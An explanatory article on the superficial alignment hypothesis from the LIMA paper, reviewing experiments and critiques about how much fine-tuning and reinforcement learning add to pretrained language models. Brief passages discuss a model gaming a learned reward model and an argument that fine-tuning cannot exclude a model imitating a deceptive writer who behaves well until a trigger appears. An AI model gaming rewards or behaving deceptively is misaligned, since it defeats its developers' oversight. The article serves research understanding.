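# The superficial alignment hypothesis and the debate over what reinforcement learning adds to language models

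## What the superficial alignment hypothesis claimed

Developers first train a large language model at length to predict text, then turn it into an assistant in shorter stages. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta AI and three universities, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that the first stage supplies nearly everything the model knows and can do, and that later training mostly settles the form in which it answers. If this is right, anyone with a good model from the first stage could cheaply make it into an assistant. Critics soon published benchmark results that seemed to count against the hypothesis. The disagreement returned in 2025 over newer models that developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

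### How a language model is built

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

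Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it assign a higher probability to the token that came next. Nobody marks answers as right or wrong, but the model still learns a good many facts and general skills because they help it predict text. For example, a model that has learned some chemistry predicts a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't.

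Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the line "How do I cook an omelette?", it may write a recipe or more cooking questions, since web pages contain both. Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people collect prompts together with the responses the model should give, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. SFT uses the same calculations as pretraining and differs only in the text.

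Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores for its own responses. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. Hired labelers first wrote demonstrations for supervised training. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the scores. The labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result is stronger evidence about what people like to read than about what a model can do, and much of the later argument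 depends on that distinction.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers have used for reasoning models since late 2024, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, makes this replacement but keeps the RLHF objective. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with the correct one, and for code, it runs the program. One reason for the change, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is that a model in training can learn to game a learned reward model. The paper also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained under such rewards. It developed long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, with reflection and checks on its own work.

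In SFT, the model trains on text that somebody else supplied, which may contain things it would never have written. In reinforcement learning, including RLHF and RLVR, it trains on its own attempts, and the reward determines which of them become more likely. A response that the model never produces earns no reward, so it can't be reinforced. This is a reason to suspect that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model could already do, but testing that requires measuring how much a base model can do.

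### The wording and its logic

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of cases. The hypothesis behind the experiment was that a model gains what it knows and can do "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to adopt when it talks to people.

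"Alignment" here means post-training in general. Writers on AI safety use the word for the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, so Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, write "adapted" instead to avoid confusion. A base model has seen forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries, advertisements and exam keys, and can continue text in the style of any of them. According to the hypothesis, post-training selects the "subdistribution of formats" in which a helpful expert replies to a question.

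Zhou and colleagues gave as a corollary that one could "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model with "a rather small set of examples". The hypothesis and its corollary together make three claims, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

The knowledge claim is that the facts a model can state come from pretraining. It would be false if a model could learn last month's news from fine-tuning and then use it. The capability claim is that a model's abilities, such as completing a proof or finding a bug in a program, also come from pretraining. It would be false if post-training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, even without adding any facts. The small-data corollary is that a small number of fine-tuning examples is enough to bring out these abilities. It could be false even if the other two claims were true, because every ability might be present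 in the base model and still take a hundred thousand examples to bring out reliably.

The corollary doesn't follow from the other two claims alone. Zhou and colleagues add the condition that alignment is largely about learning style, but they also assume, without saying so, that a style takes few examples to learn. That assumption is plausible for the tone of a polite assistant but less obvious for the layout of a long legal brief.

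A more important problem is that the LIMA experiment tests the corollary, and a true corollary does not prove the claims behind it. A fluent Spanish speaker can pick up a fair amount of Italian in a few weeks, but the Italian is still new knowledge. Similarly, a strong base model might acquire a new skill from 1,000 examples because pretraining had made it a fast learner. When 30 sample dialogues made their model much better at conversation, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless took this as support for the view that pretraining had already taught it to converse and that the examples merely "invoked" the ability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the same complaint about few-example and prompting studies in general, arguing that they show that superficial methods work to some degree but not how much of alignment is superficial.

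The experiment still provides some evidence for the hypothesis, because a poor assistant trained on 1,000 examples would have counted against it. A clear failure of the corollary would be more informative, because it would mean that at least one of the assumptions behind the corollary was false. Critics who looked for tasks on which a small set of examples was not enough therefore had a stronger test, provided that everyone agreed on what "sufficiently" meant.

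*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) also divides the hypothesis into three claims, but it makes two of them stronger. It says a model learns its knowledge "entirely" during pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely". It also says a small number of examples can "saturate" performance, which is a much stronger claim than the original corollary that a small number can be sufficient. If a model performs acceptably after 1,000 examples and better after 10,000, the saturation claim is false, but the original corollary could still be true. The stronger reading has some basis in the LIMA paper, which reported that enlarging a training set up to sixteenfold did not improve the graded quality of responses.

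The LIMA paper makes stronger claims in some places than in others. The introduction says alignment "can be" a simple process of learning a style, which a single successful case would support. The formal definition makes a general claim about models. The abstract concludes only that pretraining supplies almost all *knowledge*, leaving out capabilities. The abstract can therefore be right even if the definition is wrong.

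### Three undefined words

Zhou and colleagues did not define knowledge, capabilities or format. The ambiguity is fairly mild for knowledge. A model may correctly complete a sentence about the capital of Micronesia, then fail a question that needs the same fact as an intermediate step. Whether it "has" the knowledge depends on whether having knowledge requires being able to use it.

Capabilities are harder to define. Suppose a base model solves a competition problem once in 500 attempts, and four times in five after post-training. One reader will conclude that the model already had the ability and training made it reliable. Another will reply that one success in 500 attempts doesn't count as an ability, so training supplied it. More data will not settle the disagreement, because both readers already accept the same numbers.

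Format causes the most difficulty, since the form of an answer can affect whether it is correct. A model that has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately may get it wrong, but the same model may get it right if it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68. The written steps are part of the answer's format, but the model also uses them to do the calculation. Many of the responses that Zhou and colleagues wrote for their dataset acknowledge the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, they found that this uniform format generally improved performance, and they guessed that it helps the model form a chain of thought. If the guess is right, part of what they counted as format also functioned as a capability.

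Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace two later problems to the missing definitions. First, supporters of the hypothesis cited different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, that developers need to change only a few of its parameters, or that a well-designed prompt works without any training. It was unclear whether these reflected one phenomenon or several. Second, critics supplied their own definitions. Raghavendra and colleagues, for instance, took the hypothesis to mean that a model that already has a capability should reach its best score after very little training. When scores kept rising, they judged the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Vergara-Browne and colleagues drop the disputed terms and instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model.

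### Forerunners

Zhou and colleagues cited *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) for their corollary. Omer Levy was an author of both papers. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5, an earlier language model, on between 32 and 2,048 examples of each of 12 tasks. On trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, going from 32 examples to 2,048 changed the score by less than two points, while moving up a model size roughly doubled it. Extra examples helped a great deal on classification, multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage. The contrast also held within a single dataset, where removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions eliminated most of the benefit of extra examples. The researchers conjectured that a small or medium training set can teach an answering strategy, such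 as eliminating unlikely options, but not new facts.

That supports the knowledge claim, but it fits the rest of the hypothesis less well than the citation suggests. Elimination is a way of working out an answer, so most people would sooner call it a skill than a format, and Kirstain and colleagues thought the model learned it during fine-tuning.

OpenAI came closer to the later hypothesis in its 2022 account of InstructGPT. It wrote that one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure had only a limited ability to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. A year later, LIMA also drew its conclusion from the small amount of training involved. This inference is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it weakens as the training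 budget grows.

The third forerunner is a remark in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published two months before LIMA. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's performance on academic and professional exams appeared to come mainly from pretraining and not to be significantly affected by RLHF. On multiple-choice questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. This comparison is cleaner than most because both models saw worked examples in the prompt, so the base model did not have to guess what kind of answer was expected. OpenAI did not extend the comparison to free-response questions, where a fair one is harder to make. The RLHF also rewarded what people preferred, with no automatic check on whether a chain of reasoning had reached the right answer.

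### From format to elicitation

Reasoning models changed the debate. In 2023 researchers argued over whether post-training teaches a model format or capability. "Format" was a reasonable word for the difference between a chatbot's reply and raw web text, but it poorly describes a long derivation that ends in an answer the base model usually misses. By 2025 researchers were asking instead whether RLVR elicits an ability that the base model already has or teaches it a new one. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, connected the two disputes in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He treated the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for the elicitation view, but objected that the changes post-training makes are far from superficial. His best evidence for elicitation was that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems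 could outperform supervised training on millions of examples. The usual test also changed, as researchers now let the base model attempt each problem many times and checked whether it ever succeeded. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes the two camps. Yue and colleagues found that base models equal or overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get enough attempts, and concluded that the base model sets the limit. Liu and colleagues, in work known as ProRL, reported progress on puzzles where the base model did badly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sides fully with neither camp, concluding that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

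## The LIMA experiment and its first critics

To test the superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens. They called the result LIMA, for "less is more for alignment". Alpaca, a popular training set from the same year, has 52,000 examples.

### Data and training

The researchers took 750 examples from community websites. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, supplied 400, half of them on science, technology and mathematics. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 came from a Reddit forum where users write stories from a given premise. The researchers wrote 200 more themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, editing some slightly.

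The LIMA researchers wanted varied prompts, but responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They kept only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10. They dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They set no such maximum length for the wikiHow articles, which average 1,811 tokens and make up nearly half the training text.

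Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. LIMA's predictions on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse as training went on, but ChatGPT's grades for its responses improved. The team therefore chose a saved version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by reading its answers to 50 development prompts.

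The test set had 300 other prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a separate group of the paper's authors. In a footnote, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact" between the two groups of authors, which visibly affected the data. LIMA's test questions therefore resembled its training questions more than questions written by outsiders would have.

### Results and ties

Crowd workers saw a prompt with two answers, one from LIMA and one from a rival, and could choose either as "significantly better" or say that neither was. Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA's answer was equal or preferred in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found much the same pattern. GPT-4 chose LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time.

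These percentages count every tie in LIMA's favour. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023), objected to this framing and estimated how often LIMA would have won if the judges had been forced to choose.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
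| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The estimate assumes that the strength of a judge's preference follows a bell curve and that a tie is a preference too weak to call significant. If LIMA wins a share p of comparisons and the rival a share q, LIMA's share without ties is Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(1 − q)) / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4, the two inverse values are about −0.92 and −0.18, and their average of −0.55 gives LIMA a share of 29%. The result doesn't depend much on the bell curve, since discarding ties gives 24% and splitting them evenly gives 30.5%.

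The objection is fair, since GPT-4's answer was equal or preferred to LIMA's in 82% of cases under Zhou and colleagues' counting method. But 29% against the best model at the time is a respectable result for 1,000 examples, and LIMA still leads DaVinci003 and Alpaca whether ties are dropped or split evenly.

A larger problem is that most of the rivals had different base models. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could mean that RLHF adds little, or that LLaMA 65B was a better model to start from. Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B holds the base model fixed, because Zhou and colleagues created Alpaca 65B by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA won that comparison twice as often as it lost. This is good evidence that a small training set can beat a large one, but weaker evidence that size is unimportant, since an older OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca examples and many contain errors.

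Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them with other models' answers. They rated half as excellent and judged that six failed to do what the prompt asked. Of the 50 prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format, so the researchers added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other seven. They rated 45% of the answers to these 20 prompts as excellent and 20% as failures. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that LIMA could handle only the kinds of task it had seen in training.

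### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, the team fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples produced better responses than training on 2,000 less varied examples from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples did not improve the score.

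Later arguments have relied heavily on the last result, which depends on what ChatGPT was grading. The instructions describe a good response as relevant, clear, complete and detailed. They reserve the top grade for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and the grade descriptions never mention accuracy. A model trained on a larger dataset could therefore make fewer mistakes without earning a higher grade. The plateau shows that more examples of the same kind stopped improving the look and apparent helpfulness of the answers, as the hypothesis predicts for style, but it can't show that they stopped improving anything else.

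LIMA's 1,000 training examples each contain a single exchange, yet when the researchers held ten live conversations with the model, they rated 45.2% of its turns excellent. In six of the ten, it lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. They then retrained from the base model, adding 30 dialogues to the examples, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments. Excellent turns rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46.

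Fast learning from the 30 dialogues could explain the improvement but not the first model's 45.2%, because that model had seen no multi-turn dialogues during fine-tuning.

LIMA had also struggled when a prompt specified the parts an answer should have. After Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with such constraints, the model could write a marketing plan for a coffee shop under the requested headings, although none of the six was a marketing plan. The team tried only a few such prompts and gave no success rate.

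### The missing benchmarks

The LessWrong critic's main complaint was that the paper contained no benchmark tests. Chatbot users care whether it can pass a medical exam or write Python code that meets a specification, and a preference vote on 300 open-ended prompts hardly tests either. LIMA's prompts included requests for parenting advice, recipes and stand-up comedy. Many of these have no correct answer, and crowd workers may not know the answer to those that do.

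*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), from the same year, supports the complaint. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA models on 12 datasets, tested them on benchmarks, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with DaVinci003's. They found that a model could do much better in these comparisons than another while being much worse at mathematics. The untuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 14.5% on grade-school mathematics. Tuning it on worked reasoning raised the score to 40.0%, but GPT-4 preferred its answers only 6% of the time. When it was tuned on human-written assistant conversations instead, it scored 15.0% on mathematics, and GPT-4 preferred its answers 58.1% of the time.

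Across the datasets, GPT-4's preference correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, so it tended to prefer longer and more varied answers. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting words, and their human judges mostly agreed with its rankings. But *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people's overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency, and that people favour answers written in an assertive tone. In the LIMA study, agreement was 78% between crowd workers and GPT-4, and 82% between one crowd worker and another. This suggests that the judgments were consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they were accurate, since people and GPT-4 may share the same biases.

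Several readers thought the LessWrong critique went too far. One called it "a bit overstated" and argued that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, which may be badly designed or may have leaked into training data. Another pointed out that some benchmarks the critic wanted, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, measure capability, and that existing alignment training doesn't improve capability scores.

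The second reply is more a point in the critic's favour than an objection. The hypothesis claims that post-training doesn't change the capabilities a model gained in pretraining, and a capability benchmark is the natural way to check that. The worry about leaks was justified in LIMA's own case. The critic had said the paper should have used benchmarks such as HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference that draws on wikiHow. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found several of LIMA's training examples in HellaSwag's test set, on which LIMA's score was suspiciously high.

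Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran the kind of test the critic had asked for. They fine-tuned two of MosaicML's base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's data and on larger sets of 59,300 and 56,200 examples, which MosaicML had put together partly with benchmarks in mind. They then scored the models on 34 benchmarks and asked GPT-4 to compare their open-ended answers. For MPT-30B, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained version to the one trained on 56,200 examples 60.7% of the time. On the benchmarks, training on LIMA's data improved on the base model but fell short of training on the larger set, most clearly in reading comprehension.

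This result is consistent with the small-data corollary, because LIMA's set fell behind mainly for containing the wrong kinds of task, not for being small. When Jha and colleagues cut the larger sets down, a random 1,000 examples from the set of 56,200 gave the 30B model the same benchmark performance as the whole set, though the 7B model needed 5,000. When they combined LIMA with the small random samples, the models came close to the full sets on benchmarks and kept most or all of LIMA's advantage in open-ended answers. They trained each model only once, so small differences between them may be noise. Later researchers retested LIMA's data on mathematics, where the number of examples matters more.

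### The argument against the corollary

The LessWrong critic also thought the corollary was false in principle. The critic argued that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and implicitly estimates which one it is currently imitating. Some of these writers are dishonest or malicious, because such people wrote part of the internet. Training on a small set of polite, helpful examples makes the model more likely to imitate a helpful writer, but it can't rule out a deceptive writer who behaves well until there is a reason not to, because every example fits that writer equally well. The critic argued that RLHF might avoid this problem because it trains the model for something other than prediction.

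A commenter answered that *ensuring* safe answers was never part of the hypothesis, so the argument did not refute it. The critic replied that a false corollary would refute the hypothesis, whatever its exact meaning, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently" tuned. If they were content with a model that responds safely 80% of the time, the argument does not apply to their claim.

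The argument is also weak because it does not really depend on the dataset being small. Even a million polite examples would be consistent with a writer who is polite only until some trigger appears, so if the reasoning is sound, it counts against supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of any size. It may count against RLHF too, because a model that behaves well throughout training earns full reward whatever it would do later. The claim that a false corollary refutes the hypothesis is also too strong, because the corollary depends on the extra assumption that a style takes few examples to learn.

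The critic had a stronger case against the safety evidence that Zhou and colleagues did offer. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, in part or in full. LIMA responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It gave dosing guidelines to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog. The paper gives no safety rate for any rival model, although the 30 prompts were part of the test set and the researchers already had the rivals' answers. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether 80% was good for 2023.

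The critic added that RLHF was meant to make harmful answers rare, and that rare failures barely affect a preference vote. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers but abuses one user in ten could still win most comparisons. The LIMA experiment could not have detected this because each model answered each prompt only once. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in their discussion that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky sample could produce a weak response.

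### Choosing examples by length

Zhou and colleagues attributed LIMA's success to the quality and diversity of its examples. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that took much less work. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a later Meta base model, on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 responses, without checking their quality. On 1,030 test instructions, GPT-4 rated this model's answer higher than a LIMA-trained model's in 46.3% of cases and lower in 28.3%.

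The longest responses in Alpaca were not the ones GPT-3.5 graded highest, and most scored only 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on the 1,000 examples with the highest grades, and it lost to the model trained on the longest. The model trained on the longest examples won 72.1% of comparisons against one trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and lost 9.9%. With Evol-Instruct, a better dataset, the longest-example model won only 39.7% of comparisons against its random counterpart and lost 31.2%, so part of the benefit in Alpaca may have come from avoiding its many terse or empty responses.

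Several checks suggest that GPT-4 was not simply rewarding longer answers. LIMA's training responses were more than twice as long as the ones from Alpaca, and the two models wrote answers of similar length. Zhao and colleagues also forced models trained on other Alpaca selections to write more, and these still lost. In 425 human judgments, people told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest examples to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. Human judges did not compare it with LIMA.

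LIMA's data did better than the longest Alpaca examples in some tests. It won when the base model was the larger Llama-2-13B. With Mistral-7B, another base model, GPT-4 rated the longest examples higher in direct comparisons but gave LIMA the higher score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder questions, by 6.18 to 5.80. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, LIMA's data raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the longest Alpaca examples raised it by only about one point. Careful curation therefore seems to have helped, mainly on questions with right or wrong answers.

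These results support the small-data corollary more than they support LIMA's explanation for it. If 1,000 machine-written examples of middling quality can make a likeable assistant, tuning a base model for conversation is even easier than Zhou and colleagues had supposed. But their evidence that quality was the reason now looks ambiguous. The filter that selected their "high-quality" Stack Exchange answers removed those under 1,200 characters as well as those in the wrong style, so the half-point gain may have come partly from length. Zhao and colleagues didn't claim that length explained everything, and concluded that nobody yet knew which features of a small dataset matter most. This was still uncertain in 2025, when LIMO and s1 applied the small-dataset approach to reasoning.

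Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 longest responses to improve their structure and level of detail while keeping the content. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the rewritten responses raised its win rate from 3.16% to 6.00% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, although its answers became slightly shorter. Its average on the four benchmarks also rose, to 56.4%, a little above LIMA's. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that every version had the same base model and therefore the same factual knowledge, so the examples must have taught it to follow the right steps for a task. A supporter of the hypothesis can call this skill a matter of format, but it also produced more correct answers.

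## Benchmark scores and new facts as fine-tuning data grows

The LIMA study relied mainly on judges who chose the better of two answers. In the same year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such judges could rate a model nearly level with ChatGPT even though it did no better on benchmarks than its base model.

### Imitating ChatGPT

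Several groups had reported nearly matching ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on its outputs. This is a form of distillation, which trains one model on text written by another, usually stronger, model. Gudibande and colleagues tried it on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. They trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT responses that people had posted online, about 200 times as much text as LIMA's training set.

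About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. Like LIMA's percentages, this figure counts ties in the imitators' favour. On MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions that people typed into Google) and HumanEval (short programming problems), the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, regardless of how much imitation data was used to train them. Imitators built on larger base models did score higher.

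The models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of untuned LLaMA's answers authoritative in tone, and 99% after training on 20 million tokens. One imitator's explanation of a reinforcement learning algorithm had the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but its content was wrong throughout.

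The 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 17% to 10% after training on general ChatGPT conversations. When Gudibande and colleagues trained it instead on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the benchmark, its score rose to 22%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Format may explain part of both changes, because the benchmark gives credit only for an exact match with a reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs can lose marks even when its reply contains the correct answer.

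Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to train the model to draw on knowledge it already has. This supports the knowledge and capability claims of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since fine-tuning on even a large amount of text from a much stronger model barely changed the smaller model's abilities. But the study also weakens the evidence Zhou and colleagues had offered. If crowd workers can't tell ChatGPT from a confident imitator, their votes can't show that 1,000 examples are enough to bring out what a base model knows.

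### Scores from 0 to 10,000 examples

General conversation is unlikely to teach a model mathematics, so the imitation study provides little evidence about what fine-tuning can do when the examples match the skill. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral base models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require the model to find one fact and use it to find another. For mathematics they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

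They compared the untuned models with versions trained on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier where the data ran out (GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and the multi-hop set had 2,700). The test prompts contained no worked examples. Scores rose on every task as the amount of data grew, and the researchers fitted them with a power law, P = aD^(1/b), where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task.

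The larger b is, the less extra data helps. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The curve gives 48% at 1,000 examples and 62% at 7,500. For the same model on programming, b is 23.43, and the curve rises only from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000. Both curves are power laws, but the second poses little difficulty for the hypothesis. The evidence against the hypothesis comes mainly from mathematics and multi-hop questions.

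To check whether their mathematics result depended on test problems leaking into the pretraining data, Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and saw a similar trend. They also found that a base model that was better at a task before fine-tuning stayed better at every dataset size, as one would expect if pretraining supplies most of the ability.

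The paper compares two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples from the task's training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged their answers in pairs, using the prompt from the LIMA study.

| | GSM8K | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after 1,000 task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model | 84.4% | 20% |
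| GPT-4o preferred the task-tuned model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On GSM8K's math problems, the task-tuned model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher than the LIMA-tuned model's, so it must have been right where the LIMA-tuned model was wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the task-tuned model on almost none of them. Even if every tie fell among these problems, GPT-4o chose a wrong answer over a right one on about one GSM8K problem in six. GSM8K's training solutions are terse, and Raghavendra and colleagues think the judge favoured the chatbot style that LIMA's examples teach. On multi-hop questions, the judge's preferences agreed with the accuracy scores.

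These scores show that LIMA's 1,000 examples prepare a model poorly for mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the small-data corollary, because 1,000 mathematics examples are also "a rather small set" and raised the score to more than three times the LIMA-tuned model's. According to the fitted curve, the remaining 6,500 examples add another 14 points, so whether the first 1,000 were enough depends on the score one needs.

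### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the model learned from the extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from four versions of Llama-3-8B: the untuned model and the models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o labelled each answer for mistakes in format, reasoning and, for mathematics, calculation, and one answer could contain several kinds of mistake. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the training set grew.

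The researchers took this as evidence that fine-tuning improves reasoning as well as style. Across the versions, the number of reasoning errors correlated with the total number of wrong answers, with an r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 in multi-hop questions (1 is a perfect linear relationship). But format errors also correlated strongly with the total, with r² values of 0.93 and 0.83 respectively. With only four versions to compare, almost any two quantities that fall as the data grows will correlate strongly.

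The reasoning figure is also high partly because a wrong answer to a word problem has to contain a mistake somewhere, and once the format is right, that mistake is usually in the reasoning or the arithmetic. GPT-4o's instructions for labelling reasoning errors in mathematics even stated that the response was incorrect. The timing is better evidence than the correlations. Accuracy kept rising after the format errors stopped falling, which should not have happened if fine-tuning taught only format.

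The power law can't hold indefinitely as the data grows, because no score can exceed 100%. The curve for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K reaches 100% at about 280,000 examples, and the curve for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 reaches it at only about 30,000, which is four times the size of the training set. The law also fails at zero examples, where it gives every untuned model a score of zero. In between, it summarizes a few points reasonably well, but a curve that flattens out just beyond the last of them might fit nearly as well. The experiments show that 100 examples don't saturate performance on mathematics, but they can't show how many would.

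A model may improve steadily with thousands of examples because it is learning to reason, or because it could already reason and is slowly becoming more reliable. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) argues for the second explanation. It found that Llama-2 7B solved 97.7% of GSM8K problems when the best of many sampled answers counted. On a single try, the curve that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted gives the same base model about 21% after training on the whole training set. The 2024 paper also used GPT-4 Turbo to write new problems, enlarging the GSM8K training set from 7,500 examples to 960,000, and concluded that the additional data mainly made correct answers more stable.

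If that is right, mathematics is a case of slow elicitation, which is compatible with the capability claim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject the inference that the hypothesis is false because scores saturate slowly. The 97.7% figure probably overstates what the model could do, since a faulty solution sometimes ends in the right number, and this is more likely to happen at least once over many attempts. Error counts from one answer per problem can't distinguish learning from slow elicitation, whichever way they are correlated.

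### News the base model had not seen

Facts offer a cleaner test than skills, because a model can't have learned about later events in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. Each event has a direct question and a two-step question. For example, Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question asks for the artist, and the two-step question asks for the artist's father.

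The researchers tested the base model and a version they had already fine-tuned to answer multi-hop questions, using no facts from after the cutoff. They then supplied the news either by fine-tuning on the direct questions with their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100.

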